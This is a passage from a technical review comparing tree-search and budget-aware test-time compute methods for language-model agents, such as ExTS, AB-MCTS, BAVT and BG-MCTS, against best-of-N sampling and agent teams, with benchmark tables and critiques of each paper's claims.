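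On DROP, the ExTS search cost $15.26, compared with $26.09 for the specialist method and $36.70 for a chain that always refined the latest version. Long chains are expensive there because the model reads the accumulated history of earlier versions. In a single run on 40 tasks that involved speeding up GPU programs, with Claude Opus 4.6 and no changes to the settings, ExTS produced an average speedup of 4.36 times, compared with 4.15 for an optimised MCTS.

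The LiveCodeBench experiment is the most useful one for this section because it includes AB-MCTS. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the programs, and each method had 128 evaluations per problem on 182 problems. The search used only the public tests, and hidden tests determined whether a program was correct.

| Method | All 182 problems | 82 hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| ExTS | 46.2% | 19.1% |
| Standard MCTS | 45.6% | 18.1% |
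| AB-MCTS, Gaussian version | 45.4% | 17.1% |

On 182 problems, 0.6 points is about one problem. On the hard set, ExTS solved between one and two more problems than AB-MCTS and less than one more than standard MCTS. Its result varied by 1.4 points between runs, so the three methods are practically tied.

In Fang and Wang's test, AB-MCTS did worse than standard MCTS, which it had mostly beaten in the tests by Inoue and colleagues. Even in those tests, its lead depended on the model. On LiveCodeBench, AB-MCTS solved up to 39.1% of problems with GPT-4o against 36.7% for standard MCTS, but with DeepSeek-V3 standard MCTS was slightly ahead of all three versions of AB-MCTS. Fang and Wang used different problems and a different model. A rule's advantage over standard MCTS on one model may not carry over to the next. In both papers, the researchers' own method came first.

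### Are the better trees deeper or wider?

The two papers also disagree about what is wrong with standard MCTS. Inoue and colleagues found that AB-MCTS grows wider trees than standard MCTS, and they attribute part of its success to this freedom to widen. Fang and Wang say that standard MCTS trees are already too wide.

Fang and Wang's measurements don't settle the question in their favour. They compared tree shapes on the 92 of 216 molecules where at least one search improved on the first answer. ExTS identified 80.1% of these, compared with 77.2% for the specialist search, which allows two children per node. But ExTS's branches ended at a shallower average depth (3.73 levels against 4.43), and its best answers were at almost the same depth (1.09 against 1.03). When they limited ExTS to two children as well, it identified 78.6%. So ExTS gained only two or three molecules on this task, and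 about half of that gain came from allowing a third child.

The choice of bonus formula also had a large effect. When Fang and Wang replaced only the bonus in ExTS with the slower-shrinking one from standard MCTS, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 64.9% to 58.4%, the same as the competing method, and accuracy on K-MSE fell to 89.0%, slightly below it. On HotpotQA, removing the virtual child lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and weakening the discount for failed attempts lowered it by 7.8. Most attempts on HotpotQA fail, so keeping the search from returning to unproductive branches helps more there than carefully estimating what a new branch would bring.

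### Choosing settings from a pilot run

Fang and Wang propose four measurements for deciding how to adjust ExTS to a new task. A developer runs an ordinary search and computes them from the resulting tree.

- Failure rate is the share of attempts that produce no usable candidate. For a program this means that it doesn't run. In the two instruction-writing tasks, a new version also counts as a failure if it doesn't beat its parent.
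- Score spread is the standard deviation of all the candidates' scores, as a fraction of the range from worst to best.
- Drift measures how far the rescaled scores of existing candidates move, on average, when a new best or worst one changes the range.
- Refinement variance measures how much the scores differ among candidates made from the same parent.

| | HotpotQA | HoVeR | LiveCodeBench | K-MSE | DROP |
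|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.57 | under 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Score spread | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Drift | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Refinement variance | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

When most attempts fail, they recommend a heavier discount for failure, which added 1.1 points on HotpotQA. When drift is high, early rankings are unreliable, so they recommend the slower-shrinking bonus and no score gate, which added 1.2 points on HoVeR. When refinement variance and drift are both low, or the check is only a rough guide to the true result, they recommend bending the score scale less, which added 0.2 points on K-MSE and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench. They make no recommendation for score spread.

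The failure rate is probably the most useful of the four, because it varies enormously between tasks and is easy to interpret. The evidence for the advice on drift is much weaker. Fang and Wang classify HotpotQA, with a drift of 0.11, as a task for the fast-shrinking bonus and HoVeR, at 0.16, as a task for the slow one, but HoVeR's drift varied by 0.11 between runs. They also derived the guide from the same tasks on which they report its gains, and they haven't tested it on a new one.

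A pilot run uses up evaluations that could otherwise go to the final search. Fang and Wang ran the ordinary method with its full budget three times per task. For LiveCodeBench that is up to 182 × 128, or about 23,000 evaluations, per run, plus 50 extra refinements to measure the variance. They expect a small sample of problems to be enough, and note that a developer would often run the ordinary method anyway for comparison. For gains between 0.2 and 1.2 points, a pilot is worthwhile only if the developer will run the tuned search many times. The measurements also come from one combination of model, scorer and budget, so changing the model may require a new pilot.

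### A whole answer or a single action

In all of these tests of AB-MCTS and ExTS, each node holds a complete answer, which is scored by feedback from outside the model. In a web agent's tree, each node holds the result of one action, and its score is usually a model's rating of a half-completed task.

Both rules learn from scores, so a scorer that keeps making the same mistake misleads them more the longer the search runs. Suppose a shopping agent's three queries scored 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5, and the scorer then gives ten products under the first two a rating of 0.6 because it ignores size. AB-MCTS would have Beta(2.15, 1.85) for a new query and Beta(6.5, 4.5) for continuing. It would still write a new query roughly four times in ten, but each further rating of 0.6 narrows the distribution for continuing around 0.6, even though the products are the wrong ones.

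An agent also uses more resources to start a new branch than to deepen an existing one. AB-MCTS and ExTS count both as one evaluation, and Inoue and colleagues leave resources other than model calls to future work. A rule for an agent on a website would have to count the reset and replay a new branch needs before comparing it with the existing ones.

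## Spending less widely as the budget runs out

AB-MCTS and ExTS choose between adding a branch and going deeper in the same way however many calls are left. For the shopping agent, that choice should depend on the remaining calls. A new query needs ten calls to reach "Buy", with one to propose and one to score at each of the five steps. With eight calls left, the search could still finish a purchase from a page of results it already has, but a new query would run out of calls before reaching "Buy".

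A search that always tries five actions from a node before going deeper can use up its whole budget without finishing the task. With sixty calls, it scores five pages of results and 25 product pages, then has to stop with thirty partial runs and no purchase.

*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, by Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, tested a version of AB-MCTS in which each node held one step of a solution instead of a whole answer. With Llama-3.1-8B and 10,000 output tokens per problem, this version averaged less than one finished answer per problem on 60 competition problems. On 134 other hard maths problems, it solved 12.4%, while a single attempt solved 22.4%. When each node held a whole answer, as AB-MCTS was designed to do, it solved 31.1%.

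Agents that follow a single path can also run out of budget. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by querying a collection of linked facts. With a cap of 10 tool calls, it used them all without offering an answer on 118 of 258 questions, compared with 11 questions when the cap was 30. This happened even though the agent was told its cap and got a warning when about 80% of the calls were gone. It still answered 63.6% of the questions correctly with 10 calls, so at least 24 of the 118 answers it was forced to give when its calls ran out must have been right.

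### The Budget-Aware Value Tree, step by step

*Spend Less, Reason Better*, by Li, Deng and colleagues (March 2026), introduces the Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT), a method that takes the remaining budget into account when choosing a node. It is for agents that answer questions with a search tool. One such question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games. This is called a multi-hop question, because the agent has to identify the arena before it can look up the number of seats.

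The search has two caps, one on tool calls and one on output tokens. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a short plan that lists the facts it needs and estimates how many tool calls it will make. Every later prompt includes the plan.
2. The program gives the root a value of 0.1, the lowest on a scale that goes up to 1.
3. The program draws a node at random, with probability proportional to V^(1/r). V is the node's value and r is the share of the budget left, measured on whichever cap is closer to running out.
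4. The node's value determines the model's next instruction. At 0.8 or more, the model must answer. If the value is no higher than the parent's, the last step added nothing, and the model must try a different query or line of reasoning. Otherwise it takes one more step in the same direction.
5. The model acts, and the program asks the same model to score the result.
6. Once the search has an answer, the program keeps updating each node's value by averaging it with the values of the nodes below.
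7. If the tool calls are gone, or only 20% of the tokens are left, and there is still no answer, the model must answer from the highest-valued node without searching again. If there is an answer, the search carries on until the budget is gone and returns the answer with the highest value.

The scorer in step 5 rates the progress made by the last step instead of the whole state. Models tend to overrate a state when they judge all of it, so the prompt asks only for a change between −4 and +4 on a ten-point scale, and for −1 or less if the step added nothing useful. Suppose the first search finds the name of the arena and earns +4, which raises the value from 0.1 to 0.5. A second search that returns the same facts might earn −1 and lower the value to 0.4, while one that finds the seating might earn +3 and raise it from 0.5 to 0.8, which triggers an answer. However, one overrated step raises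 the value of every state that follows from it.

The tree branches when the random draw picks a node that already has a child, so the method needs no fixed branching factor b. The instruction to try something different doesn't create a branch by itself, because the new step goes below the same node and keeps the failed search in its history.

The exponent 1/r makes the draw greedier as the budget shrinks. The table shows the chance of picking each of three nodes.

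| Share of budget left, r | Exponent 1/r | V = 0.8 | V = 0.6 | V = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 73% | 23% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |

The search often tries the weaker nodes at the start, then behaves almost like best-first search near the end. The exponent matters even more in a large tree. If one node has a value of 0.8 and ten others have 0.4, the best node gets 17% of the draws at r = 1 and 62% at r = 0.25.

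### Tests at 5, 10 and 20 tool calls

Li, Deng and colleagues tested BAVT on four multi-hop question sets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle). The agent could search a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so a wrong step used up calls but did no other harm. They compared BAVT with majority voting among as many complete runs as the same caps allowed, and scored both by exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer.

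With GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, voting scored 0.194 with 5 tool calls and 0.334 with 20. BAVT scored 0.338 with 5, which is 14 points above voting with 5 calls and a tie with voting with 20. The paper presents the tie as beating the baseline with a quarter of the resources, but the lead is only 0.004 and the paper reports no repeated runs. Matching the baseline with a quarter of the tool calls is still a strong result.

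Voting with Qwen3-30B, a model without long internal reasoning, improved only from 0.289 at 5 calls to 0.293 at 20. Li, Deng and colleagues attribute this to runs that kept repeating the same failed path. BAVT scored 0.386 with 5 calls, though its results also levelled off at larger budgets.

They then removed parts of the method, using GPT-OSS-20B and 10 tool calls.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
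|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0.344 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.381 | 0.268 |
| Tree, next node chosen at random | 0.243 | 0.124 | 0.100 | 0.392 | 0.215 |
| Tree with scores | 0.356 | 0.265 | 0.158 | 0.456 | 0.309 |
| Tree with scores and budget rule | 0.402 | 0.413 | 0.186 | 0.552 | 0.388 |

Tree search without scores did worse than no tree search. If each of ten calls adds a step below a node picked at random, the average node ends up only 2.2 steps below the root, and many of the calls go to branches that the search never finishes. Three separate runs of three steps each would use nine calls and reach the third step every time. Being able to return to any node helps only if the search can identify which nodes are worth another call.

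With scores, the tree search beat voting by 4 points. The budget rule added another 8, which is most of BAVT's lead over voting. Almost half of those 8 points came from 2WikiMultihopQA, where exact match rose by 15 points.

The experiment doesn't show that the gain came from shifting from wide to narrow. Without the budget rule, the program still drew nodes in proportion to their values, as in the r = 1 row of the earlier table. That favors high scores only weakly, since the best of three nodes gets less than half the draws. A fixed exponent of 3 or 4, or ordinary best-first search, might have helped as much, but Li, Deng and colleagues didn't test either.

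### How fair was the comparison with voting?

Both methods had the same caps, but the token caps were small, at 2,000 to 8,000 output tokens per question for GPT-OSS-20B and 1,000 to 4,000 for Qwen3-30B. With 5 tool calls and two or three searches per run, voting could fit only one or two runs, too few for a useful vote. It also counted only runs that finished. BAVT always forces an answer before the budget runs out, and the paper doesn't say whether voting did the same. If it didn't, part of BAVT's lead at small budgets may come from the forced answer.

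The paper describes planning as part of the search and doesn't say whether the voting runs also received a plan. If all three trees had one, this uncertainty affects the comparison with voting more than the comparisons among the trees.

It is also unclear whether the caps covered the scorer. The published algorithm subtracts only the tokens the agent uses for its actions, but according to the paper's list of limitations, scoring also uses part of the token budget. The scorer outputs a single number, which takes few tokens unless a reasoning model thinks at length first. However, the scorer reads the whole history at every step, and input tokens did not count against either method's budget.

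Li, Deng and colleagues estimate that search fees made up over 90% of the money spent, given a price of half a cent per search and the low prices of small open models. If so, leaving tokens out of the count makes little difference. It would matter with a more expensive model. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, 2,000 output tokens and ten times as much input cost $0.24, while five searches at a cent each cost $0.05.

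### A second test, with smaller budgets

Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, ran BAVT on the same four question sets with Qwen3-32B. They counted a question as failed if the agent exceeded either cap. They also tested BATS, a method from Liu and colleagues that puts the remaining budget in the agent's prompt and leaves the model to adjust its plans.

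Their own method adds a controller to BAVT. Before each step, the controller compares the estimated gain per unit of budget from searching again, breaking the question down, and answering. It penalizes further searching more heavily as the budget shrinks. The table shows exact match averaged over the four sets.

| Cap on searches | Cap on output tokens | BATS | BAVT | BAVT with the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
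| 1 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

BAVT was far ahead of BATS at the two tightest budgets and behind it on all four sets at the other two. Raising the token cap from 200 to 300, with the same two searches, raised BATS's score from 0.05 to 0.43. A small change in a token cap can reverse the order of two methods, which is a good reason to be careful with the results at 5 tool calls. All four budgets are smaller than the smallest that Li, Deng and colleagues used, so the two tests don't contradict each other.

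Part of the controller's advantage comes from a final rule that tidies the wording of the answer, not from search. For instance, the rule changes "3,677" to "3,677 seated" for the arena question, because exact match gives no credit for a near miss.

Removing any one of the four parts of Fang and colleagues' controller lowered average exact match at the third budget from 0.44 to between 0.32 and 0.35, about the level of plain BAVT (0.33). The parts therefore seem to work only together. Fang and colleagues call the budget penalty the most important part, but removing it lowered the score to 0.32, within the range for the other three, so this test can't be used to rank them.

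### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Li, Deng and colleagues prove that, for any ε above zero, BAVT reaches a state with a value of at least 0.8 with probability 1 − ε if the budget is large enough. The proof assumes that some path exists on which the scorer's value rises by at least δ at every step. It also assumes limits on the number of candidate nodes and on the exponent.

A value of 0.8 makes the model answer, so the theorem guarantees an answer, though not necessarily a correct one. The value is only the scorer's estimate, and the theorem's assumptions still hold if the scorer rates a wrong path highly.

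If K is the number of steps needed to reach 0.8, the required number of expansions is

M ≥ (1/p) · (K + √(2K · ln(1/ε)) + 2 · ln(1/ε))

where p is the lowest possible chance of drawing the right node. Take a generous case with at most ten candidates, values between 0.1 and 1, and an exponent that stays at 1. Then p is 0.01. If two steps are enough and ε is 5%, the formula asks for about 1,145 expansions, while the experiments allowed 5 to 20 tool calls. An exponent that rises to 2 multiplies the requirement by ten. The theorem therefore says very little about a search with a tight budget, which is what the method is for.

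### Branching early and finishing late in MCTS

Miyamoto and colleagues (February 2026) apply the same idea to Monte Carlo tree search in their method, Budget-Guided MCTS (BG-MCTS). Each problem has a fixed budget of output tokens, and ρ is the share still unspent. Ordinary MCTS uses the budget only to decide when to stop. BG-MCTS uses ρ in three places:

- It multiplies the bonus for rarely tried branches by ρ, so the bonus shrinks to nothing by the end.
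- It adds (1 − ρ) · (depth / typical depth of a finished answer) to the score of each unfinished node. With 10% of the tokens left and answers usually finishing at step 8, a node at step 4 gains 0.45 and a node at step 1 gains 0.11.
- It scores the option of adding a new child as the average score of the existing children plus ρ times their variance. Early on, disagreement among the children encourages another one. Later it hardly counts.

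BAVT concentrates on nodes that the scorer rates highly, while BG-MCTS also favours nodes that are nearly finished. Neither checks whether a branch can still finish within the remaining budget. *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) comes closer to such a check for tasks whose actions have different costs. In its search, a tight cost limit pushes the planner to identify infeasible plans quickly.

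The main tests of BG-MCTS used text-only math problems, with no environment to act in. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens. The first set has 134 problems and the second has 60.

| Problems | Model | Single attempt | Repeated sampling | Standard MCTS | BG-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, hardest level | Llama-3.1-8B | 22.4 | 42.7 | 39.0 | 43.4 |
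| MATH500, hardest level | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 69.1 |
| MATH500, hardest level | Qwen3-32B | 73.1 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 17.6 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 26.7 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 31.1 |

BG-MCTS has the best average in every row, which is unlikely to be luck. But it solves only one to four more problems than repeated sampling, a form of best-of-N. With Llama on MATH500, the two tied at 10,000 tokens and repeated sampling was slightly ahead at 30,000. The budget also didn't count the tokens used by the scorer, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes an analysis of each step.

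Miyamoto and colleagues note that BG-MCTS can solve more problems even when it reaches an answer on fewer of them, because a larger share of its answers are correct. Unlike BAVT, it doesn't force an answer, so a search that delays answering can end without one.

In a test of the three changes on MATH500, most of the gain seems to come from shrinking the exploration bonus, which alone raised Llama's average from 39.0% to 42.4%. The rule that discourages late branching, used alone, scored below standard MCTS with both models tested. Removing the depth bonus from the full method raised Llama's score by about a point and lowered Qwen2.5's by about the same amount, but with only two runs per setting, differences this small are mostly noise. Fang and Wang also say the exploration bonus is part of why standard MCTS wastes small budgets, so a smaller bonus is probably the first thing to try when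 a budget is tight.

### Choosing a strategy for each problem

A program can also choose its search width before it starts. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to read each maths problem and pick a method: a direct answer, best-of-N, beam search or lookahead, which tries a few short continuations before committing to the next step. The model also picks the width or depth. The program repeats this ten times per problem, and a trained scorer chooses among the ten solutions.

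On the 500 problems in MATH-500, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 71.2% with a single direct answer to 81.4%. But seven of the fixed settings in the study's grid also reached exactly 81.4%. The one that used the least computation made five plain step-by-step attempts and had the same scorer choose among them, which took about 5.9 trillion arithmetic operations per problem. Bilal and colleagues argue that their method uses computation more efficiently, but they compare it with a fixed setting that needs 22 times as much.

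Qwen's choices also varied little. It picked beam search for about 1% of problems and lookahead for about a third, and lookahead's share stayed between 32% and 37% across seven areas of mathematics. Choosing a strategy per problem can help only if the choices suit the problems, and Qwen's hardly changed even with the subject. In a single run of each, the adaptive method solved four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and the best fixed setting solved three.

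## Tree search against simpler ways to spend the same budget

The model calls used in a tree search could instead go to simpler alternatives, such as more independent runs, one longer run, repeated improvement of a single solution, a team of agents, or a stronger model. For example, five plain attempts matched Bilal and colleagues' adaptive method.

### What the next independent run adds

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, model best-of-N for tasks where a scorer grades every attempt correctly. They assume that attempts are independent and that their scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A budget B buys B/c attempts, where c is the cost of one. Here B is a number of agents that each work for a fixed time, not a beam width, and c is not a cap on the search. The expected score of the best attempt is

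V(B) ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln(B/c))

The second term also appeared in Dalal and colleagues' limit on the number of candidates, where the spread came from the scorer's errors, so a larger pool favored the wrong candidates. In this case the spread is a real difference in quality between attempts, which a reliable scorer can exploit.

The square-root formula overstates the gain for any realistic number of attempts, so Wang and colleagues also give exact values. The table converts these into points for two agents, one with widely varying scores (σ = 11.8) and one with consistent scores (σ = 2).

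| Attempts | Gain over the mean, exact | Gain by the formula | Points gained, σ = 11.8 | Points gained, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18σ | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ | 18.2 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 2.45σ | 22.0 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ | 29.6 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 2.75σ | 3.26σ | 32.4 | 5.5 |

Doubling the number of attempts adds little because the gain from best-of-N grows with the square root of the logarithm of N. Going from 100 attempts to 200 adds 2.8 points for the variable agent, less than half of what its second attempt added, and half a point for the consistent agent. A model with a high mean and a small spread is the best choice for a single run, but it gains the least from best-of-N.

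We can use the same model to work out how good a tree search has to be. In the ten-step example, the beam search with b = 4 and k = 3 takes 224 calls, about 20 times the 11 calls for one plain run with its final score. If the budget covers only one beam search, its average score has to be 1.87σ above that of a single run to match best-of-20. With ten times the budget, the comparison is between the best of ten beam searches and the best of about 200 runs, and the required lead falls to 1.21σ if both methods have the same spread.

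Methods that use a lot of compute are therefore easier to justify with large budgets. This fits Koh and colleagues' result on websites, where tree search had no clear advantage over five independent runs that used similar compute.

### Ten teams of ten against a hundred agents

Wang and colleagues used the model to study teams of ten agents that work on the same task for 12 hours. Each agent has its own sandbox, and all of them can post and read notes on a shared forum. Nobody assigns work. A team's score is that of the best solution any member submits, and a program keeps the best of several independent teams.

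These teams do not use tree search, because no program picks a state to expand, restores an earlier one or discards a weak one. A team therefore has no branching factor or beam width. The agents do copy one another, a little like a beam search that replaces weak runs with copies of a strong one. In one nine-agent run, when one agent found a new best solution, six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes.

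In Graph Node Classification, one of the 12 tasks, agents write a program that sorts the points of a network into categories, and a judge scores it from 0 to 100. Using Qwen3.8-27B, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. For a budget of 100 agents, the calculation with the exact values is:

- Best of 100 separate agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7. The measured result was 81.5.
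- Best of ten teams: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1. The measured result was 95.1.

The teams lose about 1σ of the gain from extra attempts, and their smaller spread reduces the gain further. To make up for both, a team's mean has to be at least 1.4 standard deviations above a single agent's, measured by the agents' standard deviation, and it was 2.3 above.

Ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, which include writing fast GPU programs, completing formal proofs and locating the source of groundwater pollution. Separate agents won by 1.6% on Active Learning, and they also won on Kimi-Linear Decode, where almost every attempt scores zero and teammates have little to share.

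The teams beat the separate agents by 27% on average, but much of that lead came from the proof task, where they scored 54.8 against 19.0. Without that task, the average lead was about 12%. The experiment had only about ten team runs per task, so the result for ten teams is essentially the score of the single best run.

The model correctly predicted the best method on 9 of the 12 tasks. The table shows the three tasks it got wrong, and one where it predicted the best method but its estimate of the lead was far off.

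| Task | Best of 100 agents, predicted | Best of 100 agents, measured | Teams' lead, predicted | Teams' lead, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad Placement Optimization | 106.9 | 77.3 | −28.0% | +0.7% |
| Multiscale Cantilever | 14.3 | 11.5 | −17.5% | +1.7% |
| Dabic Gravity Inversion | 31.1 | 33.1 | −1.4% | +4.6% |
| KDA Chunk Forward | 15.5 | 11.8 | +0.8% | +39.8% |

The problem is clearest on Ad Placement Optimization, where the model predicts a score of 106.9 on a scale that ends at 100. Some agents fail badly there, which raises the standard deviation to 17.9, and because a bell curve is symmetric, the model also predicts scores equally far above the mean. On KDA Chunk Forward, the agents' scores cluster just below a ceiling near 12, but a bell curve has no ceiling. Before using the formula, a developer should check that the spread comes from good runs as well as bad ones.

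The two methods had equal agent-hours and GPU time, but a team member used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as a separate agent. The comparison also depends on a judge that scores solutions correctly, which many agents don't have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that without such a judge, choosing the best team would be a problem in itself.

Wang and colleagues ran a single team of 100 agents on four tasks. Ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%, though the researchers ran the large team only once or twice per task. On three tasks, they also replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports. The managed teams did worse than separate agents at every budget, because workers had to wait for the manager and learned of one another's findings only through it.

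### One longer run, or a stronger model

Doubling one agent's time from six to twelve hours raised the average score on Graph Node Classification only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two separate six-hour agents also use twelve hours in total, and the better of the two averaged 57.6. The six-hour figures come from halfway through the twelve-hour runs, so an agent that knew it had only six hours might have scored higher.

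Wang and colleagues also compared the teams with GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger OpenAI model, at equal dollar cost. They priced Qwen by its share of the GPUs, about $18 per agent on most tasks, and GPT-5.6-sol by the token. At these prices, a team of ten Qwen agents costs about as much as one or two GPT-5.6-sol agents.

On Graph Node Classification, one GPT-5.6-sol agent scored 83.0, better than anything Qwen achieved for the same money. The best of five such agents scored 84.6, which implies a standard deviation of only about 1.4. Three Qwen teams cost no more than those five agents and reached 86.9. Qwen teams beat five GPT-5.6-sol agents on four of the eight tasks. If both models are charged by the token, the best Qwen arrangement matches or beats the five agents on six.

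A stronger model therefore seems the better choice for a small budget, while cheap runs can catch up when the budget is large and the judge is reliable. Teams also helped less as the model improved. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams clearly beat separate agents on three of eight tasks and tied with them on three others. Separate agents were slightly ahead on the proofs, and they led on the browser task until both methods reached the maximum score.

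### Best-of-N and trees on the same agent tasks

*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* compares independent runs with tree search directly. In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), the AI agent team at OPPO, a Chinese phone maker, tested four methods on GAIA's 165 validation questions, which require web searches and work with files. GPT-4.1 was the agent in all of them:

- Best-of-N made four complete runs and chose one answer.
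- Step-wise best-of-N wrote four candidates for each step and kept one, so it is a beam search with b = 4 and k = 1.
- Beam search used b = 4 and k = 2.
- Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) split the beam into separate subtrees and ran an independent beam search in each, to stop the runs from becoming too similar.

In each case, a prompted model looked at all the candidates together and picked the best.

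| Method | All 165 questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 55.8% | 26.9% |
| Best-of-N | 63.0% | 30.8% |
| Step-wise best-of-N | 58.8% | 38.5% |
| Beam search | 57.0% | 34.6% |
| DVTS | 55.8% | 26.9% |

Best-of-N answered 12 more questions than a single run, step-wise best-of-N five more, beam search two more, and DVTS no more. Step-wise best-of-N did best on the hardest questions, which the team takes as evidence that exploring at every step helps with complex tasks. But there are only about 26 of these questions, so its lead over best-of-N is two questions.

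The methods had the same sampling width but used different numbers of model calls. In a ten-step task with one call per comparison, best-of-4 takes 41 calls, step-wise best-of-4 takes 50, and the beam search takes 86. The beam search therefore used about twice as many calls as best-of-N and answered ten fewer questions. None of the four methods could return to a step after dropping it.

The tree methods also depended more on the scorer, because they used it at every step. When the model rated each candidate separately instead of comparing them, best-of-N fell to 59.4%, beam search to 53.9% and tree search to 50.9%, and only best-of-N still beat a single run.

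Best-of-N sometimes failed to choose the right answer when one of its runs had found it, as agents did in the other tests. At least one of four GPT-4.1 runs was right on 69.1% of the questions, so the comparison achieved a little over half of the possible gain. Using one run from each of four different models raised that share to 74.5%, although the other three models did worse than GPT-4.1 on their own. Mixing models may therefore be a better way to get different attempts than branching within one model's run.

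The team also tried spending the extra calls inside a single run, by having a model review the agent's progress. Reviewing every step gave 55.2%, one question fewer than without review. Reviewing only steps with very low scores gave 56.4%, one question more than without review.

More search can also fail to help when going back is free, as it is with plans written as text. Zhang and Liu tested methods for finding the cheapest plan that works, and extra search computation didn't reliably lead to cheaper plans. MCTS came closest to the cheapest possible plan when plans were short. The most efficient method was bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal.

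The experiments varied the amount of computation instead of holding it equal across methods. A program can find the cost of a finished plan by adding up its actions, so the difficulty probably comes from judging unfinished plans or from the model never proposing the lowest-cost steps.

### A greedy improver against a tree search

Agents that do machine-learning research are a good test of tree search because they can score nodes without having a model rate them. Each node holds a complete program, and the agent scores it by running an experiment.

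*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six such agents on 18 research tasks, such as making a model more robust or protecting the privacy of its training data. Every agent had the same model (GPT-5.4), the same code editor and the same budget of 100 experiments, and ran three times per task. The score is the improvement over the starting program on hidden test data, as a fraction of the range from the worst possible result to the best.

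| Agent | How it chooses what to try next | Average improvement | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search with a written journal | 0.193 | 1.43 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy: keeps a change only if the score improves | 0.192 | 1.74 |
| AIDE | Tree search: improves the best program or repairs a failed one | 0.178 | 1.74 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution: changes members of a population of programs | 0.151 | 0.93 |
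| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains, one per idea | 0.132 | 2.29 |
| AIRA | MCTS | 0.132 | 1.08 |

The greedy agent practically tied with the best tree search. It had the higher average on nine tasks, the tree search had the higher average on eight, and they tied on one. Autoresearch can undo its latest change if it doesn't help, but unlike The AI Scientist v2, it can't go back further and develop a different branch.

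The tree search used fewer tokens, but the saving was probably small because each run also took about 30 hours of experiments on powerful GPUs. The scorer was better than in most agent tasks, but imperfect. The gap between the validation score that guided the search and the hidden test score averaged 0.025 for The AI Scientist v2 and 0.033 for Autoresearch. Both gaps were far larger than the difference between the two agents.

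The AI Scientist v2 and AIRA both first beat the starting program at about step 16, while Autoresearch did so at about step 9. The AI Scientist v2, which uses best-first search, caught up in the second half of its budget, but AIRA, which uses MCTS, didn't. This fits Fang and Wang's argument that standard MCTS spends too much of a small budget on branches near the root.

Zou and colleagues attribute the tie to differences between tasks in how often a small change improves the score. When many changes help, the greedy agent accumulates gains one at a time, but when few do, it stalls because it rejects every change that doesn't help immediately. On the image-learning task Solo-learn, tree search improved the score by 0.113 and the greedy agent by 0.003. On a privacy task, the greedy agent scored 0.575 and tree search 0.482.

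To test this explanation, Zou and colleagues built an agent that searches greedily until it goes a long stretch without improvement, then opens several branches from the best programs found so far and works on them in turn. With the same 100 experiments, its average improvement was 0.208, only 0.015 above The AI Scientist v2, and they designed it after seeing results on the same 18 tasks. Still, the rule takes little extra compute to try, because it opens no extra branches until the greedy search stops improving.

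The comparison may underrate some agents, because Zou and colleagues replaced their original editors and removed supporting parts to make them comparable.

### The search rule or the work inside each step

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) separated the search policy, which picks the program to work on next, from the operators, the ways the model can change a program. They combined greedy, MCTS and evolutionary policies with different sets of operators and tested them on Kaggle machine-learning competitions. The best combination raised the share of competitions with a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%.

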